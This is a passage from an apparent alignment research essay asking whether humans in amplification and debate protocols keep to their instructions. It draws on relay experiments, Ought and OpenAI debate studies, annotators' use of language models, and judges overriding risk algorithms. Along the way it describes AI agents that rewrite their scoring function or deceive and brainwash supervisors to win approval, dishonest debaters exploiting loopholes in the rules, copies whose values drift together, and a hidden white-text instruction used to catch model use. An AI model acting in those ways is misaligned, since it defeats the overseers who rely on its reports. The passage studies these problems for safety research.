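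But Byrnes wants to keep one idea from Christiano's programme, the approval-directed agent, which does only what its human supervisors would want it to do. He starts from a comparison by Abram Demski. An AI that maximises the output of a scoring function may rewrite the function so that it always gives a high score. Designers can prevent this by having the AI judge every plan with its current function, which gives a low score to the plan of rewriting it. Similarly, an AI that maximises a person's rating may deceive or brainwash her. Those plans also score badly if the AI judges them by what she would say now, before anyone has brainwashed her.

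No person could judge every plan a useful AI considers. One human considers millions of plans a year in ordinary life, and the AI would consider far more, so it would need a learned model of the supervisor to judge them. That model might differ from the real person in ways that matter. It might also know too little to judge a technical plan. Byrnes's example is a proposal to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that would mean nothing to the supervisor.

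Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it and feels ashamed of the idea before he can act on it. Byrnes suggests that an innate reward in the brain, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people feel good when they live up to such a standard.

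He also says that people sometimes act on this kind of self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even that the people they care about most will despise them for it. Designers want this sort of motive in H. A copy of H loses her salary and her supervisor, but she keeps her idea of who she is trying to be. If she takes pride in interpreting other people's questions faithfully, she has a reason to answer the question about tunnels even if nobody checks.

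This is not a guarantee. Byrnes notes that Alex might still trick Hugh if other considerations outweighed Alex's discomfort. The result also depends heavily on whom H admires. If her hero is a strict court interpreter, H will be ashamed to change the subject, but if her hero falsified papers to get refugees across a border, she may be proud to, and many people would say that H had chosen the better hero in the second case.

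One commenter on the post asked how anybody would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. The commenter also doubted that human behaviour was very reassuring, since some people may behave well partly because their intelligence is limited. If designers limited an AI's intelligence for the same reason, the commenter argued, somebody else would copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes replied that he was not proposing a plan for aligning AI. He studies what brains sometimes do in order to learn how motivation works, as the Wright brothers learned from birds without building one.

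IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects arguments that approval-directed agents may turn out to be goal-directed. An agent that picks the action with the highest approval score is still maximising something, and could find actions that score well for bad reasons. Defenders answer that the agent won't maximise because people would disapprove of it, but it isn't clear that this avoids the problem until somebody specifies the calculation the agent will use instead. Another defence is that an AI that acts on predicted approval, but wasn't trained to increase the score, is unlikely to turn its prediction errors into a plan against its users. This defence applies much better to a model that imitates H's judgement than to one that searches for whatever H will rate highly.

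Another commenter on Byrnes's post doubted his claim that methods like amplification can't reach very high ability, because GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably solved an open problem from the FrontierMath collection. But OpenAI hasn't said that it built the model by amplification, so this is weak evidence about amplification. The commenter also suspected that Alex is honest partly for practical reasons, since Hugh would turn against him if the trick came out. A copy of H who will never meet her Hugh again doesn't have that reason to be honest.

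The same commenter suggested that people want approval from the whole group they identify with, not just from one hero. An AI with this motive might come to care about its copies' approval instead of people's, and the copies' values could then drift together. That seems quite likely in a tree where every Node hears only from other Nodes. It could also happen to a team of contractors who spend all day with each other and hear from the designers once a month.

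## Do people follow the protocol in experiments?

Since 2018, researchers have had people solve problems in relay, judge fragments of arguments, and take part in debates as debaters or judges. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether these methods worked. None set out to count how often participants departed from the protocol, but their reports show what participants did when the rules hindered them.

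### Ten minutes each

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay in late 2018. Each player worked for ten minutes on a shared page of notes and code, then handed over to somebody who had seen none of the earlier work. One of the easier puzzles was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A typical puzzle would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

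The players started 40 puzzles and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. Only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players, so many of the failures are weak evidence. The longest chain had 41 people, who spent almost seven hours on one puzzle without solving it. Their code had a mistake in a single line, and none of them found it in the ten minutes they each had.

Unlike a low-level Node in HCH, every player could see the whole problem. The rules also left players free to decide how to help. Some spent their turns tidying the notes and writing out next steps instead of doing mathematics. This was still part of the task, because the next player needed it. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

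So the players fell short because they weren't able to do the task, in large part because of the time limit. They also had no reason to leave the task, since they had volunteered to solve puzzles and had nothing more important to tell the next player. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the poor results.

### Judging one step of an argument

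Ought tried a stricter design the following year, in a game described in *What we do and why* (2019). A judge had to find out what a critic thought of an album without reading the review. Two experts had read it, and one was trying to trick her. She could read at most 650 characters and ask six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to decide which expert had answered it honestly.

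Ought expected people to find good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win. Instead, many participants found tactics specific to this game and these reviews. They were following the rules, but Ought had wanted methods that would work elsewhere. One game, in which 22 people worked on 195 assignments, ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought decided that its own staff should devise the strategies and then test whether other people could carry them out, which is a move towards the overseer's manual.

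Participants hid jokes in their malicious answers, which is the closest thing to a departure from the protocol in Ought's account. Nobody had asked for jokes, but Ought thanked the participants for them.

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports a more controlled study. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotes. Another expert added quotes that counted against the argument. Some judges saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim and the quotes for and against it. If the judges found any step unconvincing, Ought counted the whole argument as rejected.

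The judges were right about 34 of the 49 claims (69%) when Ought combined their judgements in the most favourable way, which it chose after seeing the data. Other ways of combining them gave accuracies as low as 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, since 25 of the claims were false.

Ought also looked at why the method failed, using a setting that accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, judges hadn't noticed that necessary evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims showed that the critic was excited about the film spreading, but not that its politics were the reason. Ambiguous quotes also misled judges. Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotes called the activists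 "kids" and "brats", and a judge who hadn't read the review couldn't know that the critic meant immature adults. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to the rejection of eight of the 12 true claims.

These are all cases of inability, but some judges may also have reinterpreted their instructions. Different judges gave very different estimates for the same step, which Ought took as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough. A judge who doubted a smaller claim, but was told to assume it was true, might have marked down the main claim anyway. Ought doesn't report how often this happened. But the judges explained each of their 2,722 judgements in writing, and Ought published the explanations, so someone could still count the cases.

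Judges were supposed to assess each step of an argument without knowing the rest, but Ought had so few participants that many judged several steps of the same argument. Ought asked them whether what they had already seen had influenced them, and discarded the judgements of those who said yes. The rule therefore relied on the judges' honesty, because Ought would not have noticed anyone who was influenced but didn't say so. Ought had finished these experiments by the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

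### Debaters who got round the rules

Around the same time, a team at OpenAI was running debates between people about physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains that one debater honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They kept changing the rules because the dishonest debater kept finding ways around them.

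| Rules | How a dishonest debater could get round them | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters take turns to write whatever they like, up to 350 characters | Ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them, and repeat the most persuasive points | The debate narrows to one disputed claim, and the judge decides on that |
| The debate narrows to one claim, with 250 characters for each argument | Use a vague phrase and later claim whichever meaning is convenient | Debaters can question earlier copies of their opponent and quote any contradictions |
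| Debaters can question copies | Present an argument so long or confusing that neither debater can find the flaw | Nothing yet |

In the ice puzzle, for example, a dishonest debater could talk about the displacement of "the iceberg" without saying whether this included the air inside. The claim was true under one meaning but supported the wrong answer under the other. An honest debater could point out the ambiguity, but it was hard to explain clearly in so few words.

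The dishonest debaters were doing their assigned task, which was to win with a wrong answer. But they show how rules can fail when someone has a reason to look for gaps. An H who wants to tell the council about its water supply also has such a reason, and unlike the debaters, she would be working against the people who wrote the rules.

Barnes and colleagues also relied on participants to keep to the spirit of the rules. Since nobody can copy a person, one version let debaters go back to an earlier round if an opponent's answer surprised them. A debater about to lose could have kept going back forever. The team thought relying on good faith to prevent this was fine for a trial of rules meant for AI systems, but it means they assumed the kind of cooperation this report is about.

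We learn less about the judges. The first were Mechanical Turk workers, who rushed through the debates as fast as they could. This slackness wasn't the main problem, because debates still didn't work reliably when the team switched to clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one.

Later judges had to assume that one debater was perfectly honest and accept anything both debaters agreed on. If a debate ended early because nobody was contesting an objection, they also had to draw certain conclusions from that, though the team was fairly sure these weren't quite right. A judge who thought the same might have ignored that instruction and used her own judgement. The write-up doesn't mention whether anyone did. Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the project.

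### Judges who already have an opinion

The physics judges probably didn't care much about melting ice. A judge with strong opinions about the subject may be more tempted to ignore the debate, because she thinks she already knows the answer.

Early studies didn't take this into account. Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in these studies were more accurate with debate.

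For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges for their opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an initial answer and a confidence rating, exchanged messages with either two AI debaters or one AI adviser for three rounds, and then answered again. All the debaters and advisers were GPT-4o.

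Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges. For sceptics it was only 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Being a sceptic made little difference to accuracy. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%, and both groups improved by about seven points. A judge's first answer mattered much more. About three-quarters of verdicts were the same after a debate as before it. Based on figures from Rahman and colleagues, debate corrected about 45% of wrong first answers. It corrected 62% of those from judges who had been unsure, but only 33% of those from judges who had been very confident.

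So the judges' existing beliefs still shaped most of the verdicts. Debate mainly protected judges from bad advice. When a single adviser argued for a falsehood, judges who had started out right gave in about half the time. In debates, where someone argued for each side, only about 15% of right answers became wrong. But a single adviser who told the truth corrected 75% of mistaken judges, many more than debate did. Hearing both sides seems to make people harder to persuade in either direction.

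This is mildly good news for anyone worried about answers that ignore the question, since a debater who gives one will have an opponent who can object. But we can't tell from the study how many judges departed from their task. A sceptic who marked a true claim false may have sincerely believed it was false, or she may have been convinced by the debate and refused to admit it. The judges' written justifications might help separate these cases, though a judge who refuses to admit something in her verdict may not admit it in her justification either.

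*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 follow-up, also measured judges' beliefs before they saw a debate. Its gain in human accuracy, mentioned earlier, would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. The paper claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the data give no reason to think the rise was more than chance.

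Debaters may also adjust to the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), AI models tended to prefer positions that matched the judge's persona over those that matched their own prior beliefs, even though they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If debaters with this tendency could choose their subject freely, they would probably look for what the judge cares about most.

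None of these experiments tests the high-stakes case. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, and nobody's life depended on the verdicts. The debaters ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the best current models, and stronger debaters could change the results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier research on four oversight games, including debate, in which overseers succeeded less often as the systems they oversaw got stronger. Most importantly, nobody offered the judges a good enough reason to break a rule.

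### An experiment that would count departures

Researchers could make such an offer fairly cheaply. Suppose one participant, the asker, wants to know which of two bus routes on a map is shorter. A second participant, the judge, sees the map and an answer from each of two debaters, and the asker receives only the answer the judge picks. One debater names the shorter route. The other ignores the question and writes, truthfully, that the asker will earn an extra £10 by typing a certain code on the last page of the study. The asker has no other way to learn about the code. The judge can check the offer against the study's rules, and she earns the same whichever answer she picks.

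The researchers would vary the value of the code between £0, £1, £10 and £50. They would also give different judges different instructions:

- Pick the more useful answer.
- Pick the answer that best answers the question.
- Pick the answer that best answers the question, even if the other one would do more good.

A judge who picks the code follows the first instruction but breaks the other two, so the group given the first instruction shows how many people think the money is worth more than the route.

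Each judge would see the tempting pair once, among several ordinary pairs. She would then be asked which answer dealt better with the buses, and paid a small amount if she got it right. A judge who picked the code departed from the task if she knows the other answer was better on buses, and misunderstood if she thinks the code was better. The group with the worthless code would show how often people pick an irrelevant answer out of carelessness.

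There are 12 combinations of value and instruction. With 300 judges for each, or 3,600 in all, the researchers could measure a departure rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. Even if every judge picked the code, the bonuses would cost about £55,000.

The results could also show why people stick to the task. In the toy model, p is close to 1 here because the judge can check the offer. If a stricter instruction only raises c, the cost of breaking the rule, fewer judges should break it at £1, but more should do so as the bonus grows. If the instruction instead makes judges feel that the choice of question isn't theirs to reconsider, as Raz's soldier felt about his orders, few should break the rule however large the bonus is.

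*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a theory of oversight, allows for human error by requiring each system's designers to supply an upper limit on how often a person will carry out a check incorrectly. If departures from the protocol become much more common as the stakes rise, a limit measured on ordinary questions could be far too low for important ones.

A few variations would help test proposals discussed earlier. The researchers could give half the judges a button that sends the asker a separate note about the code. If nearly all the departures from the instructions then disappeared, that would strongly support giving H an approved way to raise more important matters. The researchers could tell other judges that no asker will see the answer they pick, and that their verdict will only help train an AI adviser for later askers. This is closer to the position of Collman's debate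 judge, who can already use the information herself and votes to get more information like it. The researchers could also let an AI system argue for the code, with and without an opponent who argues for following the instructions.

None of the experiments described above made judges an offer like this. It would be a useful test, but it couldn't settle the most extreme cases. If none of 300 judges departed from the protocol, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is a lot for a system that asks H millions of questions. Judges might also break a rule to save a life even if they wouldn't break it to get a stranger £50.

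## Do annotators and officials follow their instructions?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest evidence comes from people who already work under instructions alongside AI systems. Annotators label or rank language models' outputs, usually for pay and with written guidelines, and developers train models on the results. Judges in many American courts see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to jail someone. Both groups often depart from what the designers asked, for reasons that range from saving time to showing mercy.

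### Whose judgement do the designers want?

Developers use annotators mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three views of whose preferences the ratings should reflect. In the first, "extension", annotators apply the designers' judgement to more outputs than the designers could read themselves. In the other two, "evidence" and "authority", annotators contribute their own judgements.

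Suppose an annotator has to pick the better of two stew recipes, and she picks the vegetarian one because she wants people to eat less meat. She has departed from the task if the designers wanted the recipes judged by their own standards of clarity and accuracy, but she has followed it if they wanted to learn what people like her care about. H's job in amplification combines both kinds of task. The designers want H's own view of how much disruption a cheaper tunnel is worth, but not of whether the city should be asking about tunnels.

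OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Agreement below 75% counted against applicants but didn't rule them out. OpenAI also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts.

Hiring people who agree with the designers should reduce departures from instructions, but it also makes their records less informative. An annotator who shares the designers' opinions can follow both her instructions and her own views, so nobody learns which she would drop if they conflicted. An applicant who disagrees can also give the expected answers until she is hired, like the H who complies only to stay on the project.

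### Disagreement without a difference in values

Designers can measure how often annotators disagree, but this is a poor measure of how closely they follow the guidelines. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets. That noise can come from mistakes, haste, vague guidelines and honest differences of opinion, so the figure doesn't show how often annotators depart from the guidelines.

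Random error makes deliberate departures hard to detect. Suppose an annotator labels 10,000 outputs and gets 20% of them wrong at random. That makes about 2,000 wrong labels, and the total typically varies by about 40 from one batch to the next, so ten deliberate departures would not be noticeable. If all ten fell among 50 questions about meat, a supervisor would have to think of checking those questions separately to detect them. The supervisor would then expect about 10 wrong labels and find about 18, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

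Even a pattern like that might not reflect anybody's values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. They make up a preference from whatever the context suggests, or read the same question in different ways. For example, an annotator who has never wondered whether a chatbot should joke about funerals still has to give the joke a score. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment.

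A study of two RLHF datasets found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. So a developer who took the original majority as the public's values would often have been recording something else. These annotators may have been trying to answer honestly, in which case they were closer to being unable to do the task than to departing from it.

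Removing inconsistent annotators won't remove one who ignores the guidelines to promote a cause, though. Someone who marks down every meat recipe is consistent, and she has more influence on the majority once the others have gone. To look for deliberate departures, designers could ask the same question a week later in different words. An annotator who had no opinion or was rushing may well change her answer, but one who departed on purpose probably won't. Designers would then have to ask her what she thinks the guidelines require, since a person who has misread a rule will also break it every time.

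### What monitoring catches

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents should handle private information, is a good example of current annotator monitoring. Its annotators came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. They read guidelines, worked through a practice example, and then each judged six items and explained their judgements in writing. Earlier trials with small groups had led the researchers to simplify the instructions, reduce the workload, set a minimum length for the explanations, and add warnings about contradictory answers.

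A language model then checked how specific each explanation was. The researchers reviewed the work of annotators whose explanations it often flagged, and if they confirmed that an annotator's work was poor, they deleted all of it. They also removed obviously rushed work. At least two people judged each training item and at least three judged each test item, with more brought in when there was no clear majority.

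Most of these checks deal with carelessness and confusion. An annotator who wrote a detailed case for her own theory of privacy would probably pass an audit for specificity, and she would spend a sensible amount of time on it. The other annotators might outvote her, unless they shared her theory. But her reasons would be on file, so a researcher could check them for departures from the instructions, which isn't possible when annotators only click on the answer they prefer.

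Annotators had to commit to an answer of their own before they could see an analysis of the item and revise. This part of the design would also be useful for debate judges. The difference between the two answers shows what the analysis changed, but not whether it corrected an oversight or led the annotator to abandon a sound opinion.

### Workers who hand the task to a model

Annotation and similar online work often pays by the task, so workers earn more per hour by finishing sooner, and language models make that easy. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise texts. They estimated from keystroke records and a detector for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

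A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to, and making it harder with measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half, so roughly 15% still used one.

This looks like slackness. The workers wanted to save time, and there is no sign that they were trying to make the summaries serve a better purpose. Those in the group without instructions weren't breaking a rule. A few may have thought that the model would do a better job, and the follow-up gives them some support. It found that model-assisted summaries were of high quality, though very alike, and that summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the important keywords.

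A supervisor who checked only quality might therefore prefer the work of the people who broke the rule. That would be a serious problem for amplification, which asks H questions to get H's own judgement. If H pastes her questions into a chatbot, the trained model learns the chatbot's judgement instead of hers. If the chatbot and the model in training share a base model, the trained model might also pick up traits from the chatbot that appear nowhere in the answers, as in the owl experiments.

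Both estimates are three years old, and models have become much more capable since, so today's rate could be very different. Developers still have to guard against annotators using language models. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked annotators to choose between pairs of AI-written research plans, and caught one of them using a language model in a pilot. The team told the annotation company to enforce a strict ban, and hid instructions in the guidelines in white text, which a person wouldn't notice but a model would read if somebody pasted in the whole document. One case can't establish a rate, and the trap only works on people who don't read what they paste, whereas an annotator who departs from the guidelines on purpose has probably read them carefully.

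### Virginia's judges and the young

Courts provide better evidence of people putting their own values first. In the 1990s, Virginia lengthened sentences for violent offenders and, to make room, aimed to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A state commission built a points checklist to predict who would be convicted of another serious crime within three years. From July 2002, courts across the state used it for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. If a defendant scored low enough, a ticked box on the front of the judge's paperwork recommended diversion, usually probation instead of jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision.

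Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the change. Their data covered tens of thousands of felony convictions, according to the Washington Informer. People who only just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But only 44% of those recommended for diversion received it.

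Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score to test whether the judges knew something about the defendants' risk that the checklist had missed. Among defendants with the same official score and recommended sentence, this second score didn't predict whom the judges diverted, but those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants.

Young people reoffend more than older people, so the checklist gives them high scores. But courts have long been lenient towards them, because people regard them as less to blame and likely to grow out of crime. Stevenson and Doleac therefore think the judges had a different aim from the checklist's, and hadn't simply misjudged the risk. In the published version of their paper (2024), they describe the pattern as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

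The judges' discretion had large effects. After the checklist was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation in which every judge followed the checklist, it rose by 15 points. The published version adds that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall, so the judges' discretion helped young defendants but also led to more incarceration in total. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

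Leniency can't explain most of the overrides, because 56% of recommendations for diversion ended with a harsher sentence than the form suggested. *Judging Risk* gives some other reasons, drawn from surveys of judges. A strong majority of the judges said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and a judge is unable to send somebody to a treatment programme that doesn't exist. Some didn't fully know that the tool was available. A sizeable minority were very uncomfortable with its aims or use, including one who said they paid little attention to the worksheets and "also don't go to psychics".

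People's own judgement can also be worse than the rule. Among defendants with higher scores, judges were about 3 points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), also found signs of discrimination against Black offenders, although the recommendations did reduce jail time for people with low scores. (The "judge" in all this is partly shorthand, because most cases ended in guilty pleas and prosecutors influenced many of the sentences.)

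These judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation without breaking their instructions. Virginia's sentencing guidelines were voluntary, and the box only widened the range of sentences that counted as complying with them. A judge who ignored the box and chose an ordinary sentence within the range didn't have to write down why. The judges' job under the law was to consider blame and mercy as well as risk.

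### Bail judges with only one permitted aim

A judge deciding whether to release somebody before trial has a much narrower job. In the city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the law directs judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, which means few missed court dates and few new arrests before the case ends. Judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a risky teenager out of mercy would depart from the assigned task.

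The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

It is hard to tell whether those overrides were good, because a strict judge releases fewer people and may see less misconduct for that reason alone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores.

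Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the most lenient judges, who released nearly all their defendants, got much the same mix of defendants as other judges. By looking at how misconduct changed as judges released more people, the researchers could estimate what would happen if a court released everybody below a given score.

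About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released defendants at the same rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. An estimated 14.7% of all defendants would offend or miss court if released, compared with 15.9% of the defendants whom judges chose to release. A version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same main result.

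Angelova and colleagues tested whether other aims, like those of the judges in Virginia, could explain these judges' apparent mistakes. A judge who secretly goes easy on the young, for example, will release some risky young people and detain some safer older ones, which makes him look bad at predicting misconduct. But his leniency can't explain why he releases the wrong people among young defendants alone. The study therefore compared judges with the algorithm separately by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Giving more weight to serious crimes changed the results very little, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer between races.

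Most of the failure looks like error. The weaker judges also overreacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing in which someone else was charged with serious violence committed while on release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges showed no such drop.

These tests can't exclude every private motive. A judge who went easy on parents could do badly within every age group. Judges may also have been both merciful and inaccurate. The clearest sign of other aims comes from the court where other aims were legitimate. Telling people plainly that only one thing counts may reduce departures from instructions, or it may teach people to keep quiet about their other reasons.

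### Mercy or fear of blame?

More recent work in Kentucky suggests that judges also override recommendations to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

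So the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk. Albright's explanation is that it also made mistakes less damaging to them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, the newspapers will probably report it, but the judge can say that the algorithm recommended release. Stevenson and Doleac suspected something similar in Virginia, where sentences for rape fell after the state introduced a tool that could only raise the recommended maximum. A low score may have let judges be lenient with less fear of blame.

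Public attention can instead push judges to follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct had hardly changed. In the toy model, the election temporarily raised c, the penalty for ignoring the recommendation, without changing what the judges thought was right.

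A copy of such a judge, like a copy of H, would have no career to protect. If the original judge was cautious mostly for fear of blame, the copy might release far more people.

### When overriding the system is the job

A judge who receives a risk score is there to disagree with the algorithm some of the time. The EU's AI Act explicitly allows for such disagreement with AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. Providers must supply the system in a way that makes this possible.

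The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for those uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

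Article 14 also says that overseers should stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Overseers can therefore be too obedient as well as not obedient enough. If an official approved 10,000 recommendations in a row, we should probably wonder whether she had read them, whereas HCH is designed for H to answer every question exactly as assigned.

The difference comes from the person's role. The official checks an answer produced by a separate system, and her independence protects the public when that system is wrong. In HCH, H has no separate system to check, because the system consists of her answers. When she departs from her instructions, the departure becomes part of the output, and the person who asked about tunnels can't tell that anyone has overridden anything.

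An official's independence also has limits. The stated aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An official who reversed a credit decision because the applicant was her cousin would be using her power to override for a different purpose, and her employer would have to distinguish that from a proper override.

A city that used an amplified system could have both kinds of person, with H exercising judgement inside the system and an official deciding whether to act on the result. If an exaggerated estimate favoured cancelling a tunnel, the official might refuse to cancel it. But she would first have to suspect the estimate, and the example of the bail judges suggests that people with the power to override a system can't necessarily tell when it's wrong.

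### How much could a supervisor find out?

Christiano replied to worries about H partly by arguing that a team can monitor systematic differences between what contractors do and what designers want. The Virginia study partly supports this, since researchers could see leniency toward young defendants in the records without anyone having to admit to it.

Detecting the age gap took many records, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.5 points between younger and older defendants, a researcher would need roughly 900 people in each group, and for a gap of 1 point, nearly 39,000. Somebody also had to think of checking for an age difference. Designers who don't know what H cares about could test hundreds of topics, but they would find some patterns by chance and have to check each one on new answers.

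Assessing one particular person is even harder. The bail judges had decided about 600 cases each on average, but Angelova and colleagues still thought their estimates were generally too imprecise to measure an individual judge's performance reliably. Counting overrides wouldn't have helped, because good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and disciplining those who did so most often would have punished some of the best judges.

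Both studies also had a recommendation to compare each decision with, and later court records that showed what the released defendants had done. The designers of an amplification system have no official answer to compare with H's answer about tunnels, and the real cost may take years to emerge.

Written objections, suggested earlier for H, would have helped in Virginia too. The state already required judges to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. If it had also asked every judge who ignored the box for a one-line explanation, the researchers might not have had to infer from statistics that judges were showing mercy. People don't always give their real reasons, but a judge who thinks it is right to be lenient to the young has little reason to hide it.

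Judges are in some ways a harsher test than HCH would be, because they get tired and worry about their careers. But they also differ from one another. If one judge were copied into every courtroom, her leniency toward young defendants would apply throughout the state.

Annotators and officials are a much easier test in the most important respect, because they have less reason to abandon the assigned task. An annotator who slips her own values into one label out of thousands can expect to change almost nothing, so she has little reason to do it. A judge can change a defendant's life, but she does so by choosing a sentence, which is her assigned task. Neither has centuries of research to draw on, or a chance to tell a government something far more valuable than the answer it wanted. Nothing in these records resembles the person who writes "42", and the closest match is to the Node who reports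 £3.3 billion because she would rather the city didn't dig.
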